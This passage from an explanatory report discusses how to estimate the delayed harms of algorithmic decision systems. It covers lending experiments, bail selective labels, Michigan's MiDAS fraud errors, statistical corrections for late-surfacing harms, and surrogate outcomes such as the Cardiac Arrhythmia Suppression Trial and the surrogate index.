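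Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender $400 and each default costs it $2,500. The 80 defaults cost $200,000 and the other 320 loans earn $128,000, so the sample costs $72,000. That is about 4% of the $1.7 million the lender makes on its 6,000 ordinary loans. Riskier applicants make the test more expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. On those terms, if Monedo had recovered half of what each defaulter owed, it would have lost about $158,000 on its random sample, or $80 a loan, although it would have made some of those loans anyway.

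Randomising a smaller share of decisions reduces performance less. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomising 8% of decisions lowered the performance score by about 0.5%. Debt collection differs from lending, but this result suggests that the loss can be modest if decisions are frequent and each has low stakes.

Random approvals can also correct a lender's mistakes about a whole group. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated a model that wrongly refused everyone in one group and so never received data that could prove it wrong. When the lender approved some refused applicants at random and also let people improve their applications and reapply, it eventually approved 53% of the group, compared with about 59% if it had not made the initial mistake.

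The harm to borrowers is harder to justify. In the example, 80 people default on loans that the lender expected to go badly, and the defaults stay on their files for seven years. The lender could reduce this harm by sampling mostly from applicants just below its cut-off, offering smaller loans, and not reporting defaults from the test. But it would then learn less about applicants furthest below the cut-off, and repayment on small loans may not predict repayment on large ones.

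### Bail decisions

Courts have the same gap in their data, but they cannot easily run this kind of test because few people would accept a judge releasing defendants at random. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) formally describes the gap in bail decisions, where researchers see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant. A judge who wrongly releases someone may hear about it within months, but no one can see that a jailed defendant would have come back, so almost all wrongful detentions are never discovered.

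Researchers have used differences between judges as a partial substitute for an experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) did this with a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges almost at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. The researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court. They remove the 10 that an algorithm rates riskiest, as if those defendants had been jailed. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City data that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

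Contraction gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also works best if judges differ only in how strict they are. A lenient judge who is unusually good at spotting risky defendants would release a safer group, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calculates a range for an algorithm's performance instead of a single figure, because judges may act on information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only a range in that situation. It can give a single figure only by assuming that the records explain who was released and that every type of defendant had some chance of release.

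### When a fair lending rule lowers later scores

A lender can also harm people by approving them, and the harm may look like progress at first. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues modelled how a group's credit scores change after a lender adopts a rule meant to treat groups fairly. One such rule requires equal approval rates across groups, and another requires equal approval rates among the people in each group who would repay.

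In the model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while the scores of refused applicants stay the same. In one set of calculations with US credit scores, the researchers assumed a rise of 75 points and a fall of 150. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected change in a borrower's score is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is two-thirds, so a loan to anyone less likely to repay lowers their score on average. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when *p* is 80%. If it seeks only profit, it will therefore refuse some people whose scores a loan would probably have raised.

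Suppose this lender approves 30 people in a group of 100, each with an 85% chance of repaying. The group's average score rises by about 12 points. An equal-approval rule requires the lender to approve 20 more. If these 20 have a 70% chance of repaying, the average gain grows to about 14 points. If they have a 50% chance, the gain shrinks to 5 points, which leaves the group worse off than if the lender had simply sought profit. At 30%, the average score falls by 4 points. The approval rates look equally fair in all three cases on the day of the decision, and the harm appears only when borrowers start to default.

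The same fairness rule can help or harm depending on whom it brings in, so the paper does not argue against such rules in general. The researchers also showed that these rules are more likely to help when the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay. The model covers only one round of lending, assumes that the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying, and ignores what refused people do next, such as turning to a more expensive lender. The study did not follow real borrowers.

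Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds of lending and found that examining a single step gives an incomplete picture of long-term effects. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the same fairness rule can shrink or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people respond to decisions. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that evaluators should treat a prediction system as a policy intervention and measure its effect on people's outcomes as well as its accuracy. For a lender, that would mean tracking applicants' finances for years, including those of applicants it refused.

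### False fraud findings in Michigan

Some false debts come from the government. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claims with wage records from employers. It often spread someone's earnings evenly over three months, so a person who had worked for six weeks and then lost their job could appear to have claimed benefits while earning a wage.

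The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within about ten days, it could determine that they had committed fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $1,000 might owe $5,000 plus interest. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds, which is how some people first learned of the accusation.

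Claimants and a legal organisation sued in federal court in April 2015. Later that year the agency stopped the fully automated findings, and it then reviewed the old cases. Of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, about 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison does not show exactly how much they helped, but their involvement was clearly not enough. By August 2017 the agency had reversed about 44,000 findings and refunded some $21 million.

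Compensation took longer still. In a separate case, the state argued that the people suing had missed the six-month deadline, which it said started when the agency issued the fraud finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline started when the state took their money. In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Refunds could not undo the bankruptcies that some people had filed for after the agency demanded money they did not owe. A bankruptcy from 2015 could stay on a credit file until 2025, eight years after the agency had finished its review. Disputing the entry would probably not have helped, because the bankruptcy really had happened.

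## How can a harm rate be estimated before most cases are known?

Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 cases a year and harms one person in every 1,000 cases. Half of these harms never come to light. The other half surface after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of ten years, so about 9.5% of those still hidden surface each year. The numbers are invented, but a ten-year delay is close to the average for death row exonerations.

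### Twenty known harms out of 300

After three years of steady use, the system has harmed 300 people, and 150 of those harms will surface eventually. The chance that one of the 150 has surfaced depends on its age. For a harm that is *a* years old, the chance is 1 − e^(−*a*/10), or about 5% after six months and 26% after three years. The harms have every age from zero to three years, so the evaluator needs the average chance. After *T* years of steady use, this is:

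F(*T*) = 1 − (10/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/10))

F(3) is 0.136, and 13.6% of 150 is 20.4. So about 20 of the 300 harms are known.

| Years in use | Harms so far | Harms that will ever surface | Share of those already known | Known harms | Apparent harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 13.6% | 20 | 1 in 14,700 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 36.8% | 184 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 68.3% | 1,025 | 1 in 2,900 |

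Dividing the harms known so far by the number of cases would give a rate nearly 15 times too low after three years and more than five times too low after ten.

The count also makes the system seem to be getting much safer, although its harm rate has not changed. Of the 20 harms known after three years, about 11 come from the first year of use, 7 from the second and 2 from the third.

### Dividing by the fraction discovered

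The number of known harms is roughly the total number that will ever surface, multiplied by the fraction of them that has surfaced so far. Dividing the known harms by that fraction therefore estimates that total. In the example, 20.4 / 0.136 = 150.

This estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases. For a count of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is 12 to 31, so the corrected number could be from about 90 to 230.

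The assumed mean delay affects the estimate even more than chance does. With a mean of five years, the same 20 cases would give an estimate of about 80 harms, and with a mean of 20 years, about 285. The known cases are a poor guide to the true mean, because after three years nobody can have seen a delay longer than three years. The average delay among the known cases would be just under one year. An evaluator who took that as the true mean would conclude that most harms had already surfaced and estimate about 29 instead of 150.

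Even with the right delay, the correction accounts for only the 150 harms that will eventually be discovered. The other 150 never enter the count, so estimating their share requires other evidence.

### Checking cases at random

The most direct evidence comes from auditing randomly chosen cases, with reviewers looking for harm whether or not anyone has complained. If they checked 30,000 of the 300,000 cases, they would expect to find 30 harms, which implies 300 in total. The correction gives only 150, which suggests that half the harms will never surface.

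The result is imprecise, because chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 200 to 430. Even if the evaluator knew the figure of 150 exactly, the share never discovered could be anywhere from about 26% to 65%. Reviewers can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the cases that seem risky, provided they know each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

US hospitals offer a real example, though it concerns medical care in general, not AI. *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reviewed the records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found that about a quarter had been harmed. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* then compared these harms with the hospitals' own reports and found that the hospitals had missed half of them. Often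 the staff did not consider an event to be harm, or said that it was not standard practice to record it. Some of the staff therefore knew what had happened, so the missing half is not the share of harms that nobody discovered.

A sample of 770 was enough because harm was so common. If harm occurred in one case per 1,000, a sample that size would probably contain one harmful case or none. An audit also finds only what reviewers can recognise in the file. They may see that a program overlooked a tumour, but they can't yet tell whether the error will harm the patient.

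### A model borrowed from advertising

The simple correction applies one harm rate and one delay to everybody. Advertisers developed a more detailed method because they have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Someone who clicks on an advert may buy the product weeks later, so a click without a purchase may be a lost sale or one that hasn't happened yet. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with this by estimating two things together for a person with characteristics *x*:

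- *p(x)*, the probability that the person ever buys
- *λ(x)*, the rate of an exponential delay, so that the average wait among buyers is 1/*λ(x)*

The model is fitted by maximum likelihood, meaning that the computer looks for the formulas for *p* and *λ* under which the actual data would have been most probable. Each click contributes one of two terms:

- For a purchase after a delay *d*, the term is *p(x)* × *λ(x)* × e^(−*λ(x)d*). The person had to be a buyer, and the wait had to be *d*.
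- For no purchase after an elapsed time *t*, the term is 1 − *p(x)* + *p(x)* × e^(−*λ(x)t*). Either the person will never buy, or they will buy but the wait is longer than *t*.

The second term stops the model from treating every recent click as a failure. Suppose a shopper who clicks has a 10% chance of ever buying, and buyers wait five days on average. After 30 days without a purchase, the chance that the shopper will still buy is about 0.03%, so the advertiser can safely record the click as a failure.

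The same calculation is much less helpful for late harm. In the worked example, a case has a 0.05% chance of producing a harm that someone eventually discovers. If no harm has been discovered after three years, the chance that one will be is still 0.037%.

Several of the model's assumptions are also doubtful for AI systems. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, list six, including that the probability of a purchase stays fixed over time, that a purchase cannot be undone, and that almost no purchases come after a set window, which was 30 days in their data. For an AI system, the harm rate can change with every update, an apparent harm may turn out not to be one, and the window would have to last decades. The assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution is doubtful even for shoppers. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for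 Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays are often periodic and vary from case to case. Their more flexible version of the model predicted purchases better, but no version can learn the distribution of delays longer than any in the data. Many harms can also be discovered at once, as OxRec's wrong scores were when inspectors read the code.

Estimation is also difficult when few harms are known. Safari and colleagues found that Chapelle's model, with about 100 predictors, often failed to converge when fitted to the first two weeks of data, when few purchases were known. Twenty known harms would be far too few to fit that many predictors.

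Advertisers also find out quickly whether a correction works. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods for handling delayed clicks on video adverts at Twitter. The method that did best in a week-long live test entered each advert in the training data as a "no" immediately, added it again as a "yes" if a click came, and adjusted the weights to allow for the duplicates. It earned 55% more per thousand advert requests than treating every missing click as a "no". This works when nearly all the clicks arrive within hours, but with a ten-year delay, most of the "yes" entries would be missing when the developer needed them.

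### Telling "never" from "not yet"

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for longer. Their *mixture cure models* divide patients into those who will eventually relapse and those who never will. The formula for a patient who has not yet relapsed has the same form as Chapelle's second term. Patients who have not relapsed when a study ends are right censored. Gross and colleagues had the same kind of data for prisoners on death row.

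Methods for right-censored data usually assume that the reason a person's follow-up ends is unrelated to whether or when the event would happen, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) states this assumption formally. The assumption fails if, for example, patients harmed by a hospital's software are more likely to move to another hospital. The first hospital's records would then make the software look safer than it is.

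Cure models also need long follow-up. According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), a study that ends too soon cannot give a unique estimate of the share of people who will never have the event, because different answers fit the data equally well. The worked example shows how serious this problem can be when its system is compared with a second one that also harms one person in 1,000, but where 95% of harms eventually surface, after a mean delay of 20 years.

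| | Half surface, mean delay 10 years | 95% surface, mean delay 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known after 3 years, from year 1 of use | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Known after 3 years, from year 2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Known after 3 years, from year 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| All known after 10 years | 184 | 202 |
| All known after 30 years | 1,025 | 1,374 |

In one system, people have a good chance of eventually learning what happened to them, while in the other, half never will. Nobody could distinguish the two systems after three years, and even after ten, random variation could easily explain the observed difference.

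Researchers often judge whether follow-up is long enough by checking whether the curve of new events has flattened. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that this can overestimate the share who never have the event. For an AI system, that would mean counting cases as harmless when their harm has not yet been discovered. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) provides a formal test. The test assumes follow-up is long enough unless there is evidence against it, so a study with very few events might pass only because it has too little data to reject that assumption.

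Even with unlimited follow-up, a cure model would group people the system never harmed with people it harmed without anyone finding out. Only something like a random audit can tell the two apart.

### Correcting for late reports

Correcting for reporting delay is easier, and US cancer registries do it routinely. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay* explains that registries first submit a year's cases 22 months after the year ends. Cases diagnosed in 2023 reached the institute in November 2025 and the public in April 2026. Later releases add cases the registries had missed.

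Statisticians measure how much the counts for earlier years grew from one release to the next, then multiply the growth ratios together to get a *delay factor*. Suppose counts usually grow by 2%, 1% and 0.5% over the next three releases. The factor is 1.02 × 1.01 × 1.005, or about 1.035, so a first count of 1,000 is adjusted to about 1,035. Registries also delete entries that turn out to be wrong, and Clegg (2002) describes a model that accounts for both additions and deletions.

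Multiplying by a delay factor is the same as dividing by the fraction reported so far. In the worked example the factor would be about 7.3, so a mistake in it would be far more serious than a mistake in a factor close to 1.

The method assumes that future reports will arrive with the same delays as past ones. A new reporting rule, a regulator that stops sharing its data, or a sudden search through old cases can break this assumption. The National Cancer Institute does not model registries with too little history of reporting delay, and a new AI system has no such history. The correction also covers only cases that a doctor has already diagnosed, so it leaves out cancers (or AI errors) that nobody has recognised.

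### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy before any outcomes are known. One uses the model's own probabilities. If a model flags 1,000 patients and gives them an average risk of 80%, about 800 of the flags should be right, so its estimated precision is 80%.

This method works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that calibration tends to break down when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, and that the method then usually overestimates performance. If only 600 of the 1,000 patients now had the outcome, the estimate would still be 80%. The method would not have revealed OxRec's swapped formulas either, because it would have used the wrong probabilities as if they were correct.

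*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) presents a method that counts each pending case by its estimated probability until the real outcome arrives and replaces it. The method estimates these probabilities by recalibrating the model's scores on the outcomes already known. In tests on real data, it recovered the true recall (the share of actual cases that a model catches) in some settings but only partly corrected other measures, such as precision.

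The correction is also only partial when the delay depends on the outcome. A borrower can default within months, for example, while a lender needs years to confirm that someone has repaid in full, so early outcomes contain too many defaults. A random audit avoids this bias, but only if reviewers can establish the outcome straight away.

Another approach is to monitor the inputs for change. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcomes. The monitor caught every change that affected the inputs. It missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent, and no method that uses only the inputs could have caught those. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, points out that inputs can also change without affecting performance, so an alert may be a false alarm.

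*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that checks whether models that fit the old data equally well start to disagree on new cases. If they do, the system may no longer be reliable. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method rarely raises false alarms and usually catches real failures, but the detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Models that share a mistake would presumably agree and raise no alarm.

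*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how monitoring outcomes and monitoring inputs can both fail in the same case. In a simulation based on mental-health data, a model gradually got worse. When outcomes arrived instantly, an alarm that compared them with the model's predictions went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended. Monitors that checked only the inputs gave no useful warning either.

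There is little evidence on how these methods perform over many years. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related controls for AI in use. Many proposed a design or a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions or over a long period.

### When demographic data arrive late

An evaluator who also wants to know whether a system harms some groups more than others needs to know who belongs to which group. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied how late this information arrives in the records of 5.3 million adult patients at more than 1,000 US primary care practices. Race or ethnicity was recorded late for over 73% of the patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half.

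Data tended to arrive more slowly for White, Black and Asian patients than for Native American and Pacific Islander patients. Patients with late data were also older and less healthy, so an early analysis left out many of the people most likely to need care.

To measure the effect, the researchers calculated each group's rates of health outcomes for the first quarter of 2018 twice, first using only the data on race available just after the quarter ended, which covered 59% of patients, and then using the complete data. The early figure for the share of Hispanic patients who had had a common diabetes test was 5.6 percentage points too low. Across all groups and outcomes, the average error was 2.15 points. Errors were often larger for individual practices, where 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

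Some gaps between groups did not appear in the early data. In Arkansas, that data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five points. Estimating race from names and addresses did not reliably fix the errors. The study also left out about 900,000 patients, mostly because their race never appeared in a usable form, so it can't show how much their absence distorts the results.

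The study did not evaluate an AI system, but an audit of one would need the same data. The audit would also have to account for differences between groups, because harm may take longer to surface in some than in others. Suppose a system harms two groups equally often, but the mean discovery delay is 10 years in the first and 20 in the second, perhaps because the second group has less access to lawyers or doctors. After three years, the first group would have nearly twice as many known harms per person. Even if the system harmed the second group 50% more often, that group would still appear safer.

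### New versions start with no follow-up

All these calculations become harder when the developer keeps changing the system. Suppose the system in the worked example gets a new version every six months. Each version handles 50,000 cases and harms 50 people, and 25 of those harms will eventually be discovered. By the time the next version replaces it, the expected number of known harms is 0.6, and there is a 54% chance that none are known.

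If a version were twice as harmful as an ordinary one, an average of 1.2 of its harms would be known when it was replaced, and there would be a 29% chance that none were. Two and a half years later, the expected number of known harms would be about 12, compared with about 6 for an ordinary version. Random variation could still obscure the difference, and the developer would have released five more versions by then.

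Prati and de Faria show that if outcomes always take a fixed time to arrive, and that time is at least as long as the window of recent cases under evaluation, the window never contains a confirmed outcome. For example, a version that is used for one year and predicts outcomes two years away is retired before anyone can check any of its predictions.

Frequent model updates are less of a problem when outcomes arrive quickly. Twitter's system produced a new model every ten minutes, while the researchers waited up to nine hours for clicks, so each model was replaced before its full results were in. They could still compare training methods within a week, but the same comparison would take decades for harms that appear years later.

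Evaluators can pool the known harms from all versions, which would give about 20 cases after three years instead of six or fewer per version. Pooling assumes that the updates did not change the harm rate, which is often what the evaluator wants to find out.

It may be better to run the old and new versions on the same archived cases. Where their outputs match, the evaluator can still learn something about the new version from the old version's follow-up data. Reviewers can check the remaining cases by hand. If the versions disagreed on 2% of 50,000 cases, reviewers would have 1,000 to check. The comparison requires the institution to have kept the original inputs, and it is harder for software that writes text, because two versions may word the same finding differently. It also can't detect harms caused by changes in how people use the system, such as checking its output less carefully as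 they get used to it.

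## When can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

An evaluator who can't wait ten years for an outcome can measure something sooner, such as mistaken identifications, errors in medical notes or missed loan payments, and use it as a surrogate outcome. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades, sometimes with badly misleading results. They can reach the wrong conclusion about whether a new treatment saves lives even when the early measurement predicts very well which patients will die.

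### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. US regulators approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

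Doctors first gave flecainide, encainide or moricizine to the patients, who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited by March 1989. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Every patient in the drug group had therefore already done well on the surrogate.

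After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the trial's final analysis (Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers had dropped both drugs from the trial in 1989, when early results showed the danger.

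Both drugs would have looked successful in a trial that counted only extra beats. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. The trial could expose the danger quickly only because deaths were common and happened within months.

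### Prentice's criterion

In the same year as the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, this means:

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

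The left side is the probability of the outcome given both the surrogate and the treatment, and the right side is the probability given the surrogate alone. Prentice wrote the condition for events that happen over time, so the death rate at any moment, given the surrogate's history up to then, must be the same in every treatment group. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(*Y* | *S*) must differ from P(*Y*).

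The heart drugs failed this test. If they had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk of death, the treated patients would have died less often. They did not, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

Prentice's example shows how demanding the criterion is. Researchers might judge a breast screening programme by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. If they define "advanced" too narrowly, some women outside the definition will still die of breast cancer, and screening may change how many. If they define it too broadly, the group will include tumours at very different stages, and the screened women in it may have better prospects than the unscreened. Researchers who use advanced cancers to judge an AI system that reads mammograms would need a definition that avoids both problems.

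A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments under comparison. Prentice pointed out that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing two blood pressure drugs but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a surrogate that works for one AI system may fail for another that affects people differently.

### Why correlation is not enough

Cancer researchers have tested many surrogates against survival, and the results show that a surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how well a treatment works. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Some have no cancer left at surgery, which doctors call a complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse,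 progression or death of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a drug's effect on complete responses explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on these later events.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a treatment's effect on a surrogate may not predict its effect on survival. The treatment may affect survival directly, for example through a toxic side effect. Patients with milder disease may do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, which makes the two look linked even if changing the surrogate doesn't change the outcome. And doctors may act on the surrogate, for instance by giving stronger drugs to patients without a complete response, which can cancel out a difference between the original treatments.

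Other surrogates have predicted the late outcome much better. Among patients who had surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a drug's effect on the time to relapse or death explained 85% of the variation in its effect on survival. This surrogate could save years, because it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

A good surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease progressed once predicted a drug's effect on survival almost perfectly, explaining 98% of the variation in ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments for patients whose cancer had progressed may have weakened the link.

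### Combining several early measurements

Economists have the same problem with job training and schooling, whose effects on earnings take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. The method has three steps:

1. In older data that include the late outcome, estimate how the early measurements predict it.
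2. Use that formula to calculate a predicted late outcome, the *surrogate index*, for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose that in older school records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading goes with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

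This estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. Treated and untreated people must be similar at the start, which randomisation ensures. The early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, so that smaller classes affect graduation only through the two scores. And people with the same scores and background must have the same chance of graduating in the old and new data, which is called *comparability*. Athey and colleagues show that nobody can test these assumptions together while the new experiment's late outcomes are missing.

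### The job-training test

The researchers therefore tested the method on a case where they already knew the long-term effect. In the 1980s, California ran a job-assistance programme for people on welfare and randomly assigned who could use it. In Riverside County, 4,405 people got access and 1,040 did not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

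Athey and colleagues hid the late Riverside outcomes and learned the formula from 13,725 people in three other California locations. They then used it to estimate the nine-year effect from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Early data used | Surrogate index | Early employment effect, projected unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
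| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the true effect of 6.4 points. Assuming that the early gain would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect, because the gain faded.

An evaluator without the nine-year outcomes would not have known that six quarters of data were enough. The estimate from one quarter was 1.1 points with a small margin of error, so it would have looked precise even though it was badly wrong.

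The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. Among people with the same background and first six quarters, those in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower over the nine years than those elsewhere. A uniform gap like this cancels out in a comparison of treated and untreated people, which may be why the estimate still came close. Without the comparability assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from a 7.6-point loss to a 19.4-point gain.

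### Later tests

Technology companies have since tested surrogates on many more experiments, though over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) covers trials of product changes at Netflix. The index matched the two-month result about 95% of the time. Of the changes the index would have led Netflix to approve, 79% were clear successes, and it identified 65% of all the clear successes. These figures imply that only about one change in ten was a clear success, so approving nothing would have matched the two-month result about 90% of the time.

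*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months and found no detectable difference between the two estimates of the effect after the first month. But in nine long-running trials in development economics, the index tended to underestimate benefits.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. The experts largely agreed that early and late effects rarely go in opposite directions, and that a simple early version of the late measure is often hard to improve on. The platforms mostly wanted to know whether to launch a change, and for that decision the direction of an effect matters more than its size, so their experience need not contradict the job-training result.

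The experts also said that companies usually stop obviously bad changes early, so they have much less long-term data on harmful changes than on helpful ones. A surrogate that has correctly identified many improvements may therefore never have been seriously tested on whether it detects harm.

Evaluators can at least ask how wrong an earlier study's estimate of the link between the early measurement (the surrogate) and the late outcome would have to be before an apparent benefit became a harm. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) starts with that estimate, generates many variations on it, and calculates how often the new treatment would be harmful. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends the method to several earlier studies. The answer depends on how much variation the evaluator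 allows, which is partly a matter of judgement.

### Identification errors and wrongful convictions

Researchers can measure a face recognition program's identification errors in days by running it on photographs of people whose identities they know. A misidentification leads to a wrongful conviction only if police act on the match, other evidence fails to clear the suspect, prosecutors bring charges, and the suspect pleads guilty or loses at trial.

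A program can also change these later steps. Suppose that with an old method, police wrongly identify 10 of every 100 innocent suspects, and courts convict 20% of those 10, which makes two wrongful convictions. A new program reduces the wrongful identifications to five, but police and juries trust it more and look less hard for other evidence, so courts convict 50% of the five. Wrongful convictions rise by 25%, to 2.5, even though the surrogate, wrongful identifications, fell by half.

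To validate the link between identification errors and wrongful convictions, police would need to log every search, including those that led nowhere, and connect each one to the outcome of its case. Researchers could test preserved DNA in a random sample of old cases to find out which convictions were wrong, then check whether wrongful convictions were more common where the identification had been wrong. They would also need to compare many police forces to see whether those that reduced identification errors most also reduced wrongful convictions most, but there are probably too few known wrongful convictions for this comparison.

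An intermediate measure may be more practical, such as how often prosecutors charge someone after a match and later drop the case because evidence points to another person. This would capture some of the effect of misplaced trust in the match, though it would miss innocent people who plead guilty.

### Chart review and patient harm

Reviewers can count the errors in an AI scribe's notes soon after the visit. An error can injure a patient only if it stays in the record and another doctor acts on it before a test or a pharmacist exposes it. A wrong allergy is more dangerous than a wrong date, so reviewers should at least weight the errors by severity.

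Scribes may also affect patients in ways that a count of errors doesn't measure. A doctor who no longer takes notes might listen better, or might think less about the case. Either effect would violate Prentice's criterion, because two patients with equally accurate notes could have different prospects depending on whether their doctor used a scribe.

Validation is ethically complicated because reviewers who find a dangerous error have to correct it, which prevents the harm they wanted to measure. A hospital could avoid this by reviewing old visits. It could take a random sample of notes from five years ago, compare them with recordings of the visits, and check whether patients with serious errors in their notes later had more wrong prescriptions, emergency admissions or delayed diagnoses. The hospital would need to have kept the recordings. It would also need to account for sicker patients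 having longer notes, with more room for error, and worse outcomes anyway. Following the randomised groups from scribe trials would avoid that problem, but would take years.

### Early missed payments and default

Early delinquency, such as a missed payment in the first six months, is the most promising of these surrogates because it is a milder form of the outcome and lenders have complete histories for millions of finished loans.

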